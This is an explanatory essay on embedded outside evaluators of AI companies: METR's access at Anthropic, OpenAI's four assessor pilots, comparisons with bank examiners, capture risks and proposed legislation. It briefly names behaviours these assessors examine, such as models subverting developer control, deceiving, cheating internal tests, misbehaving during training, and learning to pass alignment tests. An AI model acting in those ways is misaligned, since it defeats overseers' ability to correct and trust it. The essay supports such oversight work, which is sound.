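OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such tests have often come shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing a finished model. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which an assessor can't see by using the model as a customer would.

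Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

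METR had begun work at Anthropic in August to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the project. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

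Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a notice at the top, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

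Some of these redactions are probably justified. If the worry is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing whatever doubled one company's speed would make things worse. But Anthropic chooses what to cut, and what it cuts might also embarrass the company. An assessor with deeper access sees more secrets, so it may publish a smaller share of what it knows.

METR's right to disclose redactions is still much better than the terms the Saranac Laboratory accepted from the asbestos companies, because a reader of METR's report at least knows that evidence is missing.

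The arrangement has also let an outsider compare what Anthropic said in public with what it wrote in private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic as less sure in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

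The public wording made the company sound further from the mark than it was, though it wasn't false. An employee who noticed this would have had to raise it with the people responsible for the wording, while METR could point it out publicly in writing.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic on larger points too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the same section of an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the public version to change. These reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access, but they don't show what would happen if a METR finding threatened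 to delay a major launch.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with narrower access. The details below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

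| Assessor | What it examines | Form of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months, then two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
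| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December, then a public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal has some downside for the company.

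The terms that matter most to OpenAI's safety staff govern who may talk to the assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

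Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

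The confirmation rule has a fair purpose, which is to keep an engineer's faulty recollection out of a published report. The list of approved employees is harder to defend. If an engineer who isn't on it thinks a monitor was switched off during part of a test, she can write to Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing it with her. She would probably have to identify herself to her employer, and a few weeks after Korbak's dismissal, she might reasonably decide to say nothing.

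OpenAI can ask for redactions and for time before publication, but it may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction if, as Apollo argues, the worst problems arise before release. In the same pilot, however, the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's full report without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to it. This is valuable because it gives the committee at least one source of information that executives haven't edited.

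Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no payment from Anthropic either, but used Anthropic's models for free. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, and this counts in favour of its independence.

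Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but thinks they don't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair, because the pilots run for weeks or months, and Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the terms of the fuller assessment they intend for early 2027.

### How METR compares with a bank examiner

When Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's plan in September, he compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

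The last objection is the strongest. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Federal law also forbids it to punish an employee for telling a banking regulator about a possible breach of the law. Anthropic, by contrast, could end METR's access at short notice, and the main consequence would be bad publicity.

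The agency gets most of its money from fees that banks pay, but a bank can't withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding. It can switch to a state charter and a different regulator, which gives the agency some reason to keep banks happy. An unpaid assessor like METR can be more vulnerable than a paid one if the company can shut it out at any time.

One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can disagree with a company publicly, as it did with Anthropic. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, so an examiner whose superiors overrule her can't warn depositors. A public report can't force a company to act, but it can reach legislators, customers and the company's own staff.

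METR's financial independence looks solid. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by or at the direction of employees at the leading ones. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR doesn't need a company's fee to survive.

Friendships are harder to deal with. SE Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to withdraw. People also move between AI companies and the organisations that assess them. Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR. METR now also employs Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who OpenAI reportedly suspected had received leaks from the three dismissed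 employees. So few people can do this work that a rule against all such ties might leave nobody to do it.

### Whether resident examiners go soft

Banking provides some evidence of how working for years inside an institution affects the people who supervise it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to review its supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were slow to press their concerns. One person told the review that they had seen capture happen within three weeks on the job.

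Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that the finding was the reason. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, partly because the guidance she accused Goldman of failing to meet was not a law or regulation. Segarra had a public employer and legal powers over the bank, but she still depended on managers who wanted a workable relationship with it.

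A few interviews and one disputed dismissal can't show how common this is. Statistical studies suggest that distance between supervisors and the banks they oversee is also dangerous. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche studied the 1983 move of a savings-bank supervisor's office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the staff did not move, and examinations became less frequent. The savings banks under that office then took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that after the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency closed a local office, the banks that office had supervised borrowed more and became more likely to fail.

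Neither study compares examiners based inside a bank with examiners who visit, so they don't prove that basing examiners there permanently is harmless. But they suggest that losing contact with examiners can do more harm than the sympathy examiners develop for a bank through contact. For AI companies, that is a reason to place assessors inside and guard against capture rather than keep them out.

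The usual safeguards include rotation, cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency moves the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years, and a senior examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank she has supervised. OpenAI's terms for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Rotation will be harder in AI, because an assessor who leaves one company after two years has few others to move to, and most of them are its rivals.

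### What the SAFE AI Act would change

Congress could give assessors the authority they lack. In early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

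If the evaluator inside an AI company worked for the federal government, the company couldn't end the arrangement when it became uncomfortable. Safety staff might also gain legal protection when they report concerns to the evaluator in person, because California's SB 53 covers some reports to a federal authority but none to a private assessor.

Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which is a long time if one company's models are improving at twice their earlier pace. The Commerce Department would have to recruit evaluators from the same few hundred people whom the companies and METR want. Those evaluators would still have a second loyalty, this time to a department that promotes American business, and an administration anxious to beat China might not welcome a finding that delays an American model.

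A deeper difficulty is what the evaluators would check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns against talk of "auditing" AI companies before there is anything settled to audit. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. No accepted method can measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned to pass it during training.

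AI safety has no legal minimum figure like the one bank examiners use to check a bank's capital. Evaluators could still answer narrower questions, such as whether a monitor covered every use of a model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

### Codes and licences for AI staff

A professional code, unlike a company committee's oversight, would still apply after a researcher changed employers. The best known in computing is the Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018). Under this code, members should evaluate systems thoroughly, including their risks, and take extraordinary care with machine learning. They must report signs of a risk that might cause harm. If their leaders don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", though the code includes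 a warning that careless reporting can itself do harm.

Under the code, members should also keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". It is unclear whether METR would count as one for an AI researcher. A company that had invited METR in could hardly deny that it was an appropriate authority, but could say that only the approved contacts may talk to it.

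The association can expel a member who breaks the code, but it can't stop anyone from working, and it can't expel a researcher who never joined. It also has no power over an employer who punishes a member for following the code. Staff could ask for the code in their contracts, but they would have as little leverage as company doctors who ask for an ethics clause.

Licensing would add a real penalty. BCS, the British professional body for computing, argued in 2024 that people in high-stakes AI roles should be registered professionals who meet independent standards of ethics and competence. Such a register would need agreement on what a competent safety researcher must never do, and Cotra's essay suggests that the field has little so far. If the companies' own staff wrote the rules instead, they might produce a permissive one like the rule the psychologists' association wrote in 2005.

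Outside assessors have moved faster than safety staff to set standards for disclosing the conditions they work under. Transluce will describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. The standard mostly requires an assessor to say what access it had and who could change its report, which is a smaller task than defining a safe model. Safety staff who write a company's own reports have no equivalent standard, so readers seldom learn which tests the staff asked for and didn't get.
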